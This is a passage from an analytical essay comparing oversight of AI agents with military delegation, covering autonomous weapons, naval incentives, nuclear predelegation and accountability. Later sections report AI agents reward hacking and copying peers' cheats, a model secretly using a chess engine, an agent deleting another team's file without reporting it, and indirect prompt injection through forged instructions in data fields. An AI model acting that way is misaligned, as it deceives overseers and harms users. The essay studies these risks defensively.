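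New tools, new permissions and new kinds of record should always need a person's approval, because they extend what the agent can do. A new model version is harder to judge. The company could keep 300 pairs of customer records for which it knows whether both records belong to the same customer, and run the old and new versions on them. Suppose the old model merged six pairs wrongly and the new one merges only four. If three of those four errors merge a father's record with his son's, a mistake the old model never made, the company should treat the change as substantial even though the total number of errors fell. The test takes under an hour at the agent's usual pace. The company should also repeat it after rewording an instruction, which can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new model does.

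The company should compare each new version with the last one that a person approved, for the same reason as with weapons. It also has to know when a change has happened. It can ask the developer to keep serving a fixed version of the model and to announce when it will withdraw that version.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for the harm done by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. His argument runs roughly as follows:

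1. It is wrong to fight a war in a way that leaves nobody who can justly answer for the people it kills.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, the only candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. The designers can't answer for it if they disclosed its limits. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less they control or foresee what it does.
4. The commander can't answer for it, because the commander's orders don't determine which targets it chooses.
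5. The weapon can't answer for it, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine that can't suffer.
6. Nobody can justly answer for the deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and are much more independent than the radar munition. He compared them to child soldiers, whom adults cannot fully control because they have wills of their own, but who understand too little to bear the responsibility themselves.

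The usual reply is that the premise about the commander is wrong, because a commander is responsible for the risk of launching the munition in a particular place even though the munition picks the target. An artillery officer doesn't choose where each shell lands, but knows how widely shells scatter and answers for firing them near a village. In the same way, a commander who knows that the munition misidentifies one civilian radar in twenty answers for launching it into an area that contains four such radars.

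The reply works only if the commander could know the risk. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes an April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group, which calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, ensure that people can anticipate their effects, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission. These conditions would keep the weapon close to what its commander agreed to launch. NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which The Cove quotes, does less, because a commander with no test results still doesn't know what he or she is responsible for.

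Suppose the munition dives at a hospital generator because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The commander stayed within the known limits, and the officials who approved the weapon had good evidence. Perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same could happen with an ordinary missile whose steering jams, and few people conclude that all missiles are immoral. Sparrow would answer that the machines he describes make choices, unlike a jammed fin. That difference seems small for a munition that only compares signals with a library. His argument is much stronger against weapons whose limits nobody has established, or that can change their own limits after launch.

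The law also has gaps. Command responsibility, in the strict legal sense, makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits munitions poorly because they can't commit crimes. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for the launch itself, and most war crimes require more than carelessness, though American military law can still punish negligent dereliction of duty. The drone swarm and the scattered tank formation present an even harder case, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

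A government can compensate victims without settling who was to blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Nguyen and Horowitz observe that the 2026 memorandum keeps accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes someone answerable for each decision, but it leaves the armed forces to judge themselves, as they did after the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655.

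### Who answers for the database agent

The overnight agent has no single commander. The engineer sets the job and its rules, the company decides what the agent's account can reach and whether anyone has time to check the results, and the developer trains and changes the model. Suppose the agent merges a father's and son's records, and the son's bills for a private medical test go to his father. If the engineer's rule allowed merges on name and address alone, the engineer is at fault. If the company had refused to pay for the morning review, it shares the fault. If the developer had replaced the model without notice and the new version ignored a rule the old one had followed, the developer owes an explanation.

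The son can complain without working this out first. In most legal systems an employer is liable to outsiders for its employees' mistakes at work, so he can pursue the company. The company may try to recover its losses from the developer, but developers' standard contracts commonly cap their liability.

Courts have so far shown little willingness to hold an AI system itself responsible for harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal handles small claims, so the case is a weak precedent, but the reasoning is hard to fault. In another 2024 case, a US court considered a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The court allowed the claim to go ahead but did not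 decide whether it was correct. If the theory succeeds, people harmed by an AI system could sue its supplier as well as the company using it.

Blycha and colleagues also offer a legal answer to the claim that nobody could have predicted an agent's actions. Courts in common-law countries generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. After published incidents in which agents took unauthorised and irreversible actions, a company can hardly call another one unforeseeable. This resembles the reply to Sparrow, because the company is responsible for giving an unpredictable system access to its records even if it couldn't predict which ones the system would damage.

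A new EU directive on product liability moves some of the burden to developers. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on the maker's liability, so the definition of a substantial change determines who pays as well as who approves. The directive compensates people, not businesses, and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business couldn't use it to claim for a ruined customer database.

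California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The case has only begun, but if California wins, developers could be liable for how they test a model, even before any customer has used it.

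It remains unsettled whether companies that deploy agents should pay for all the harm the agents cause, even when the companies were careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability would discourage the use of agents unless companies could manage and insure the risk. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, along with software that checks each action against the applicable legal terms. A register would help a victim find someone to sue, but it wouldn't settle how that party should share the cost with the other parties involved.

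One sensible way to divide the cost of harm is to put it on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a developer can fix a fault in a model for $1 million and 10,000 companies use the model, the fix costs $100 per company. If each company had to catch the fault with its own $500 test, they would spend $5 million in total. The developer should therefore bear the cost of faults in the model. But a company should bear the cost when the harm involves a rule about duplicates in its own database, because the developer has never seen that database.

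This division also protects the engineer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people near an automated system absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Making whoever activates a system answer for it can easily put the engineer in this position, because the engineer started it at 11 p.m. It is fair to blame the engineer for a careless merge rule, but not for a failure if the company had ordered the job, chosen the model and refused the engineer's request to wait until somebody could test the new version.

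## How officers out of contact were kept to their orders

A naval officer can misread orders, and so can an AI agent told to delete "obsolete" data, because both have to work out what an instruction means in circumstances its author never imagined. The radar munition doesn't have this problem, since it only compares signals with a library. In *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, Adam Elkus compares software agents with military subordinates, who must react to emergencies without losing sight of their orders. He thinks the useful question is how much authority a commander would trust such a subordinate with. Modern armies practise mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and leave the means to subordinates. Navies had to decide how much to delegate long before radio, when a captain could be out of reach for months.

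### An agent who knows more than the principal

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent who knows more than the principal does and may want something else. The captain of a sailing warship knew the wind, the state of the hull and the strength of the enemy. The Admiralty, which ran the navy from London, learned of these weeks later and mostly from the captain, so it could hardly tell bad luck from lack of effort. The captain might well prefer chasing a merchant ship, which could make him rich, to risking his life against a warship.

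Suppose disobedience is worth $g$ to the agent, the principal detects it with probability $d$, and detection costs the agent $L$. An agent who cares only about gain obeys if

$$dL > g$$

If capturing a merchant ship against orders would earn a captain £2,000, and losing his command would cost him £20,000 over his career, the Admiralty needs more than a 10% chance of catching him to deter him. It can watch him more closely, give him more to lose or reduce the temptation.

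By 3 a.m. the database agent also has more information than its principal, because it has read thousands of records while the engineer slept. It has no financial motive, but its training may have favoured something slightly different from what the engineer needs, such as summaries that look complete rather than summaries that list every obstacle.

### Logs, prizes and half pay

In "The British Navy Rules" (2002), the economist Douglas Allen argued that many of the Royal Navy's odd customs in the age of sail were solutions to this problem. The temptation came from prize money. From 1708 the crew shared the value of any enemy ship it captured. The captain received three eighths, or a quarter if he served under an admiral, who took the other eighth. In 1762 the two captains who took the Spanish treasure ship Hermione earned about £65,000 each, when a captain's pay was at most a few hundred pounds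 a year. Prize money kept captains alert and at sea, but it also drew them away from enemy warships.

The navy's Fighting Instructions told fleets to fight in a single line, and British admirals preferred to attack from the upwind side. Allen argues that these practices discouraged captains from avoiding battle, because a captain who hung back left a visible gap in the line and couldn't easily flee into the wind.

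Officers also watched one another. The captain, the sailing master and the lieutenants each kept a log, which they had to hand in to receive their pay. If a captain blamed a calm for missing a battle, his lieutenants' logs could contradict him. Because the logs were the officers' own accounts rather than instrument records, the officers could agree on a false story, but a lieutenant who lied for his captain risked his own career.

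That career depended heavily on the Admiralty. Once an officer became a post-captain, he rose to admiral by seniority alone, but seniority didn't guarantee him a ship. The navy had more captains than ships, especially in peacetime, and captains without one lived ashore on half pay with no chance of prizes. In Allen's account, prize money therefore both tempted captains and made a command so valuable that few wanted to lose it.

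Naval officers out of contact faced the threat of court martial. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929), courts martial routinely followed important battles until Nelson's time, and one or more captains had to explain their conduct even after a victory. Many of the faults look trivial today. The US Army's after-action review also examines both successes and failures, but without punishment.

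In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, Farrell (2005) objected that Allen mistakes a collection of bargains for a deliberate design. Admirals took a share of their captains' prizes, dockyard officials expected payments for prompt repairs, and promotion depended on patronage at least as much as merit. On this view, such rules survived because powerful people profited from them. Farrell drew these examples from Patrick O'Brian's novels, which are well researched but fictional. Allen replied in the comments that he had tested his theory as well as telling a plausible story. He wrote that it explains why privateers (private ships licensed to raid enemy trade) did without such rules, why the army sold officers' posts and the navy didn't, and why the rules faded in the nineteenth century. Privateers are a good test because their owners and captains both wanted prizes.

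Later evidence on patronage gives Allen some support. In *Patronage for Productivity*, Voth and Xu studied the battle performance of more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849, and found that those with family ties to the top of the navy outperformed those without. This shows that the system worked better than its reputation suggests, but not that anyone designed it.

A more basic doubt is how much the incentives contributed to the navy's success. O'Brien and Duran question whether incentives, seamanship, bravery and similar advantages come close to explaining the superiority of a navy that was the largest in the world by 1815. A large enough fleet can win even with mediocre rules, so it would be rash to credit the logs and half pay with the victory at Trafalgar, although they plainly gave captains reasons to do as the Admiralty wished.

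### The execution of Admiral Byng

In May 1756 Admiral John Byng met a French fleet off Minorca, where French troops were besieging a British garrison. His line fell into disorder, and the leading ships were soon fighting with little support. His flag captain suggested pressing ahead as an example to the other ships. Byng refused because that would have taken his flagship out of its place in the line.

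Byng had sat on the court martial that dismissed Admiral Thomas Mathews from the navy after Mathews broke the line off Toulon in 1744 to attack the enemy. According to the naval historian Clowes, Byng now spoke of "Mr. Mathews's misfortune" and said he would try to avoid it. The French sailed away, neither side lost a ship, and Byng withdrew to Gibraltar. The garrison on Minorca surrendered at the end of June.

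The government recalled Byng based on the French admiral's report, which reached London before his own and exaggerated the size of the British fleet. Byng learned of his recall 44 days after the battle. A court martial then found that he had not done his utmost to relieve the garrison or destroy the enemy, an offence for which the Articles of War allowed only the death penalty. The judges found no cowardice and unanimously asked for mercy, writing that he might be guilty only of an error of judgement. Marines shot him on the quarterdeck of the Monarch on 14 March 1757.

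The navy punished Mathews for leaving the line of battle. It later punished Byng, partly for staying in the line and partly for going back to Gibraltar. An officer reading both verdicts would have struggled to know what he could safely do.

Simple arithmetic shows how punishment can distort judgement. Suppose an unorthodox attack wins 70% of the time and the orthodox one 40%. Winning is worth $W$ to the admiral, failing by the rules costs him nothing, and failing after breaking them costs him $L$. He will choose the better attack only if

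$$0.7W - 0.3L > 0.4W$$

which means only if $W$ is greater than $L$. The navy wants the better attack in either case, but an admiral who fears for his career will choose the one that is easier to defend in court.

Byng's execution led at least one good officer to refuse a command. Rear-Admiral Temple West, who had led the front of the line at Minorca, declined because he could answer for his loyalty but could not answer with his life for always being right. The historian N.A.M. Rodger, whom Massie quotes at length in *The Execution of Admiral Byng*, thinks the execution made officers much more willing to attack. After 1757 they knew that many things might go wrong in an attack, but "the only fatal error was not to risk it".

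Statistical evidence supports Rodger. *Encouraging Others*, which uses data from 963 courts martial, reports that men related to Byng performed markedly better after the execution, as did captains related to other convicted officers. Officers who still had other important connections improved little, which suggests that losing a protector motivated officers more than the moral example did.

West and Rodger can both be right. The execution made officers bolder, because timidity was now the more dangerous mistake for them, but no better at judging when boldness was foolish. The Admiralty usually wanted boldness at sea.

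By the late nineteenth century, the danger was that officers would obey orders they should have questioned. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"* summarises the historian Andrew Gordon's argument that the Victorian navy was so centralised its commanders might carry out insane orders. In 1893, for example, Vice-Admiral George Tryon ordered two columns of warships to turn towards each other when they were too close together to do so safely. Rear-Admiral Albert Markham hesitated, then obeyed, and his ship rammed and sank Tryon's, killing 358 people.

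### Nuclear authority granted in advance

In the 1950s American planners feared a Soviet strike that would kill the president within minutes and leave nobody to order a reply. They turned to predelegation, giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), President Eisenhower began in late 1956 by letting air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of US forces in the Atlantic and Europe and of Strategic Air Command. The instructions applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" left no room for a presidential decision.

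The authority was broader in some situations than in others, as William Burr of the National Security Archive explains from documents the government later released.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | Attack them without asking, but only in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Soviet attack on US forces abroad | Attack the hostile forces if the president was out of reach or defeat was imminent, but not Soviet territory |
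| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory, through Strategic Air Command, if nobody could reach the president |

In the last two situations the commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president or a successor, as far as the command's survival allowed. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also requires that a nuclear attack on the United States has actually occurred, that the commander has authenticated it by an approved procedure, and that communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff is impossible. Losing contact with Washington was therefore not enough on its own, since a broken cable could also cause it.

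Other limits governed how commanders could respond. A February 1957 draft, in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, restricted them to necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to respect agreements with allies and to warn bomber crews and other manned forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Eisenhower also insisted that senior commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority further down, for instance to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. The database engineer has the same reason to control what authority sub-agents inherit.

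Eisenhower's instructions set limits on objects, actions, conditions and purpose, but the published parts contain no expiry provision. Britain's letters of last resort, by contrast, lapse when a prime minister leaves office. Kennedy inherited Eisenhower's instructions and let them stand, and Johnson approved a version in March 1964 that was "basically the same". During that year's election campaign, Johnson denied any such authority existed.

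Officials worried about misuse from the beginning. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a commander facing a large Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. Two years later Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, worried more that a commander might mistake one accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. McNamara concluded that only the president should decide on a launch, but he still recommended the renewed instructions in 1964.

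No commander ever used the authority. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the conditions were well drafted, because no Soviet attack ever tested them. The texts the State Department has published also omit most of the operational limitations, which matter most, so outsiders can't check them.

### The always/never dilemma

McNamara's change of position makes more sense as a response to what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. Predelegation, for example, makes retaliation possible after the president's death but increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war by mistake.

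Suppose two officers make mistakes independently, and each fails to carry out a valid order 2% of the time and acts without one 0.1% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Who has to act | Fails to act on a valid order | Acts without a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two officers, both needed | 4% | 0.0001% |
| Two officers, either one enough | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Requiring both officers makes an unauthorised launch a thousand times less likely but doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Letting either one act does roughly the reverse. In practice the gain from a second officer is smaller, because both may believe the same false warning.

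In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a crew without the code couldn't fire them. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, because a submarine that couldn't receive the code would be useless when it was needed. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to cooperate to fire a missile.

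The database agent mostly avoids this dilemma because it does little harm if a merge doesn't happen tonight, so the engineer can concentrate on "never". A security agent faces both halves of the dilemma if it must cut off an intruder but must not cut off the company's own hospital customers.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers cornered a Soviet diesel submarine, B-59, in the western Atlantic. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the submarine's crew apparently never heard of it. B-59 was too deep to receive radio messages, its batteries were almost flat, and parts of the boat were hotter than 45°C.

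Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on the submarine B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down and decided to surface after talking to Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard.

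Orlov's account doesn't describe a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refused, though popular versions of this conversation do. In his 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close to it, which a captain could have taken for an attack. Some other veterans of the operation doubt that Savitsky gave the order Orlov remembered.

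The veterans also disagree about the rules. One captain recalled an admiral saying before departure that they could use the torpedo if an attack breached the hull. Another remembered that using it required an order from Moscow. Savitsky did not have permission under either version, because the hull was intact and Moscow had sent no order.

If Orlov is right, the captain came close to ignoring a written limit. The orders didn't explain how to tell a signal from an attack, or what to infer from days without news. Somebody had to doubt that the war had started and say so to an exhausted captain who thought it had. That supports giving officers room for judgement, but the captain was using the same freedom when he ordered the torpedo readied. The case is better evidence for having a second officer with enough standing to object than for leaving one officer to decide.

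It is also evidence of luck, because all four submarines on the mission carried a nuclear torpedo and Arkhipov was aboard only one.

### What made such delegation tolerable

Governments could accept these risks because they knew a good deal about the people they trusted and had some power over them. Some of the same safeguards apply to AI agents.

| Safeguard | Officer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long selection | Years of service under other officers before a command | Has it in another form: tests and trial runs, which a new model version partly resets |
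| Shared training | Common drills and doctrine, so that superiors can predict a decision | Has it: copies of a model share all their training, and also its faults |
| A career at stake | Promotion, prize money and the threat of half pay | Lacks it: the company can stop using the agent, but that takes nothing from it that the company can rely on it to value |
| Fear of punishment | Dismissal, disgrace or, for Byng, death | Lacks it: penalties in training shape the model beforehand, but no court martial awaits it in the morning |
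| Fellow officers who could object | Arkhipov on B-59 | Has it in another form: a second model or a permission check, if either can block an action |

An agent's actions are easier to detect than a captain's were. A complete tool log records every action, whereas the Admiralty had to compare a few diaries. But under $dL > g$, even certain detection doesn't deter the agent if the penalty $L$ is zero. The engineer can't make the agent fear the review, so the engineer has to make the most harmful actions impossible rather than merely forbid them.

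Training penalties can still go wrong in the way Byng's punishment did. A model may learn to continue when it should stop if its developer penalises unfinished jobs much more heavily than unauthorised steps, and it may learn to ask about everything if every unauthorised step carries a heavy penalty.

Fellow officers may be the easiest safeguard to recreate for AI agents, though a second copy of the same model would be less independent than Arkhipov was and so a poor check on the first. A model from another developer would be more independent, but it would also need the power to refuse, since an officer can see that an order is dangerous and still carry it out, as Markham did with Tryon's.

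## Where the comparison with general AI agents fails

A munition has no career to lose either, and armed forces still send it out of contact. That suggests that bounds, expiry, defaults on lost contact and records could be enough for AI agents too. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Bounds set in advance, expiry, defaults on lost contact and records keep out-of-contact weapons tolerably safe.
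2. They do so because such a weapon has few possible actions, limits that somebody can check, local effects, a fixed task and tested behaviour.
3. General AI agents are like these weapons in all five respects.
4. So the same devices will keep general AI agents tolerably safe.

If the analogy fails because agents differ from weapons, the devices may still work on agents for some other reason. But anyone who relies on the devices then has to give that reason and can't simply cite military experience.

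### How safe is tolerably safe?

The weapons with a good record are ones that officials chose to field. The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR mine, for example, but the Pentagon rejected the riskier LOCAAS loitering weapon. So the record is mostly evidence that the devices work on weapons officials had already judged easy to control. Even then there were failures, such as the mines left in Kuwait.

"Tolerably" also implies a legal standard, the principle of proportionality. A commander may lawfully attack an air-defence radar knowing that the blast will probably injure a farmer nearby, provided that the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. The UN experts' draft text, quoted in Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), includes proportionality among the rules that human judgment is supposed to uphold.

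A company has no such licence. Even if tidy records are worth far more to it than one customer's privacy, it isn't entitled to send his medical bills to his father. A safety record that is good enough for war may therefore not be good enough for an office. But wrongly merging two customers' records kills nobody, so a company can reasonably accept many more mistakes than a commander can, though the military record doesn't settle how many.

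### Why the devices work on weapons

The argument's explanation is plausible for the radar munition. Its bounds are easy to write because it can only attack a signal or ignore it, and a clock and a position sensor can check the remaining bounds. Expiry works because the munition leaves nothing running after its two hours. Its task doesn't change in flight, so the commander can choose a sensible default beforehand, and test firings can resemble real ones.

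The Pentagon's principles are written for AI with a fixed task. The Department of Defense directive requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests it within those uses. Companies, by contrast, buy general agents largely because nobody has to define every use in advance.

These features don't guarantee safety, however, because the operating conditions also have to match those of the tests. Patriot could only fire or hold fire, had a fixed task and had been through years of testing, but it still shot down two friendly aircraft in a war unlike the one its designers had expected.

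The directive is also a narrower precedent than it appears. It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and the latter are the military systems most similar to software agents. When the 2023 version came out, Horowitz explained that other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add another requirement, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. The exclusion is therefore no evidence that time limits and senior approvals would fail for software, but nobody can cite the directive as experience with code that acts by itself across a network.

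Leaving out unarmed platforms matters because most of the harm an AI agent can do comes from information that other people or systems act on. A surveillance drone can cause deaths in the same way, by reporting the wrong building to a gun crew.

### More actions than anyone can test

Suppose six radars are transmitting inside the munition's box. The flight can end in seven ways, with an attack on one of the six or with no attack, and a tester can examine all seven. Suppose the database agent chooses among ten possible requests at each step. Its first 20 steps could then follow $10^{20}$ different sequences, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years to check them all.

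Permissions reduce the number of choices an agent has at each step, but the number of possible sequences still multiplies with every step, so testers can only sample them. Checks on single requests also miss any harm that comes from the sequence as a whole.

The agent's effects aren't local either. The munition's blast is limited to a radius, but a wrongly merged customer record may pass to the billing system a minute later and to an outside mailing company by morning. This can happen even when the agent stays within its bounds and has no access to either one.

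A software fault can affect many more AI agents than munitions at once. Munitions of the same type share software, but a commander launches only a few at a time. When a developer updates a model that thousands of companies use, the same new fault may appear in all of their agents by the next morning.

Agents can also learn from one another to reward hack, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

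The habit carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. The only goal of these tasks was to pass a check, so the percentages may not apply to work on a customer database. The large gaps between the groups are more informative.

This undermines the exposure sums for agents that work together, because those sums treat mistakes as independent. It also complicates record-keeping. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat. A log of refused requests helps a human reviewer, but other agents that read it may try the same requests, so sub-agents shouldn't be able to read one another's logs.

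### An order the agent has to interpret

Unlike the munition, the database agent has to decide what its instructions mean, and its reading may be reasonable and still wrong.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess against the best chess programs. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Hoang thought this apparent cheating might occur because a model trained to use tools counts them as part of "your ability". When a second version of the task defined the phrase as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five attempts.

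Five attempts are too few to show that the problem is gone. A model that used the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five attempts about one time in twenty. But the change from 20 out of 20 is too big to be luck, so the wording mattered.

Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security exercises with three versions of the instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

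Astra may have misunderstood its task, whereas the models in the security exercises had been given an explicit ban. A better definition can correct a misunderstanding, but it only partly helps when a model disregards a rule. An engineer usually can't tell from one bad merge which of the two caused it, so it makes sense to guard against both by defining "duplicate" in the instructions and having the database refuse any merge without matching dates of birth.

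### Who decides when to ask

Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the problem goes beyond wording because agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation, which earlier military software left to people. The argument concerns the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), particularly agents that combine sensor data, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture for a commander.

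Suppose a commander says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. An older system couldn't take on that task unless somebody had programmed the system for it, and its designers fixed the level of confidence at which it had to consult a person. An agent can make its own plan. It may send another drone, compare scraps of colour in three camera feeds with the hostage's clothes, and decide that it has enough evidence. Even if the designers wrote a rule about when to consult a person, the agent's language model has to interpret the rule. The agent also divides the commander's aim into smaller goals, reorders them as things change, and draws on its memory of earlier missions. It can therefore act differently in two situations that look identical to an observer.

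Davidovic proposes a modest test for whether human judgment still matters, which is that it should help explain why the outcome happened. The munition passes because the commander's choice of box, hours and target type largely explains why it hit that radar. But the engineer's instruction to tidy the database doesn't explain why the agent merged a father's record with his son's, which resulted from the agent's own rule about names and addresses.

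One objection, a short form of the argument from precedent, is that people already exercised their judgment when they designed, tested and launched the system. Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide every step, but replies that the system's sub-goals and memory can change so much that the original intention no longer explains the result.

Another objection is that humans can monitor the agent, but Davidovic doubts that anyone could follow its decisions in real time without a second AI system, which would have to do some interpreting of its own. The people in charge would then be judging whether the second system works rather than whether the target is right.

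Having a person make the final decision to strike may not be enough if the information they rely on is incomplete. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left a solid alibi out of the file. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's selection of evidence explains the charge. An engineer who approves an agent's overnight work based on a summary that leaves out the fact that a file is missing is in much the same position.

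This is the best argument against treating agents like munitions, but it has two limits. First, a rule about when to ask needs interpretation only if the model applies it. Software outside the model can block every merge where the date of birth is missing, however the model understands its instructions. Davidovic recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. Second, under the test of explanation, human judgment explains the merges again, including the wrong ones, if the engineer reads and approves the merge rule in the evening.

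Davidovic reasons from what such agents could do, with little evidence from actual use. The paper's main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, and Davidovic acknowledges there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core. But the Pentagon plans to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to its January 2026 AI strategy, which the paper quotes. If that happens, armed forces will have agents for which their experience with munitions is a poor guide.

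### Orders that only look like orders

An enemy who jams the munition blocks its commander's messages, and the munition keeps the bounds it had at launch. A decoy can make it attack the wrong target within those bounds, and the directive requires weapons to resist this kind of spoofing, but a false radar signal cannot give it a new task.

An AI agent receives the engineer's instructions and the customers' data in the same form, as text, and can tell them apart only by wording and context. An attacker who can fill in an address field could redirect the agent by writing what looks like a note from the engineer, asking it to send the customer list elsewhere. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Bomber crews on the fail-safe system checked a code to make sure an attack order was genuine, but ordinary text contains no code for the agent to check.

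Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Attackers had 15 different attempts at each model. The chance that at least one succeeded was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says attackers used to tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, but now write elaborate passages that look like instructions at first and then like ordinary context.

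Even a 2.3% chance of success over 15 attempts is a concern, because planting text takes almost no effort. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to work, the chance per attempt would be about 0.16%, and an attacker who planted 300 of them would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts resemble one another.

A forged order also bypasses the default on lost contact, which starts only when messages stop. The agent appears to be in touch with its principal, so it carries on. Limits on the agent's permissions and time still help. If its account can't send data outside the company, the database or network blocks the request no matter who seems to have written it, and the agent's access still ends at 5 a.m. The company should also make sure that only the engineer's login, not a message to the agent, can widen the agent's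 permissions.

### How often agents cheat

Buyers of AI agents now have some independent test results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

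| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If agents cheated on the nightly database job at the same rate as in these scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about three nights a year, Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 229. A routine job may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios written to detect cheating.

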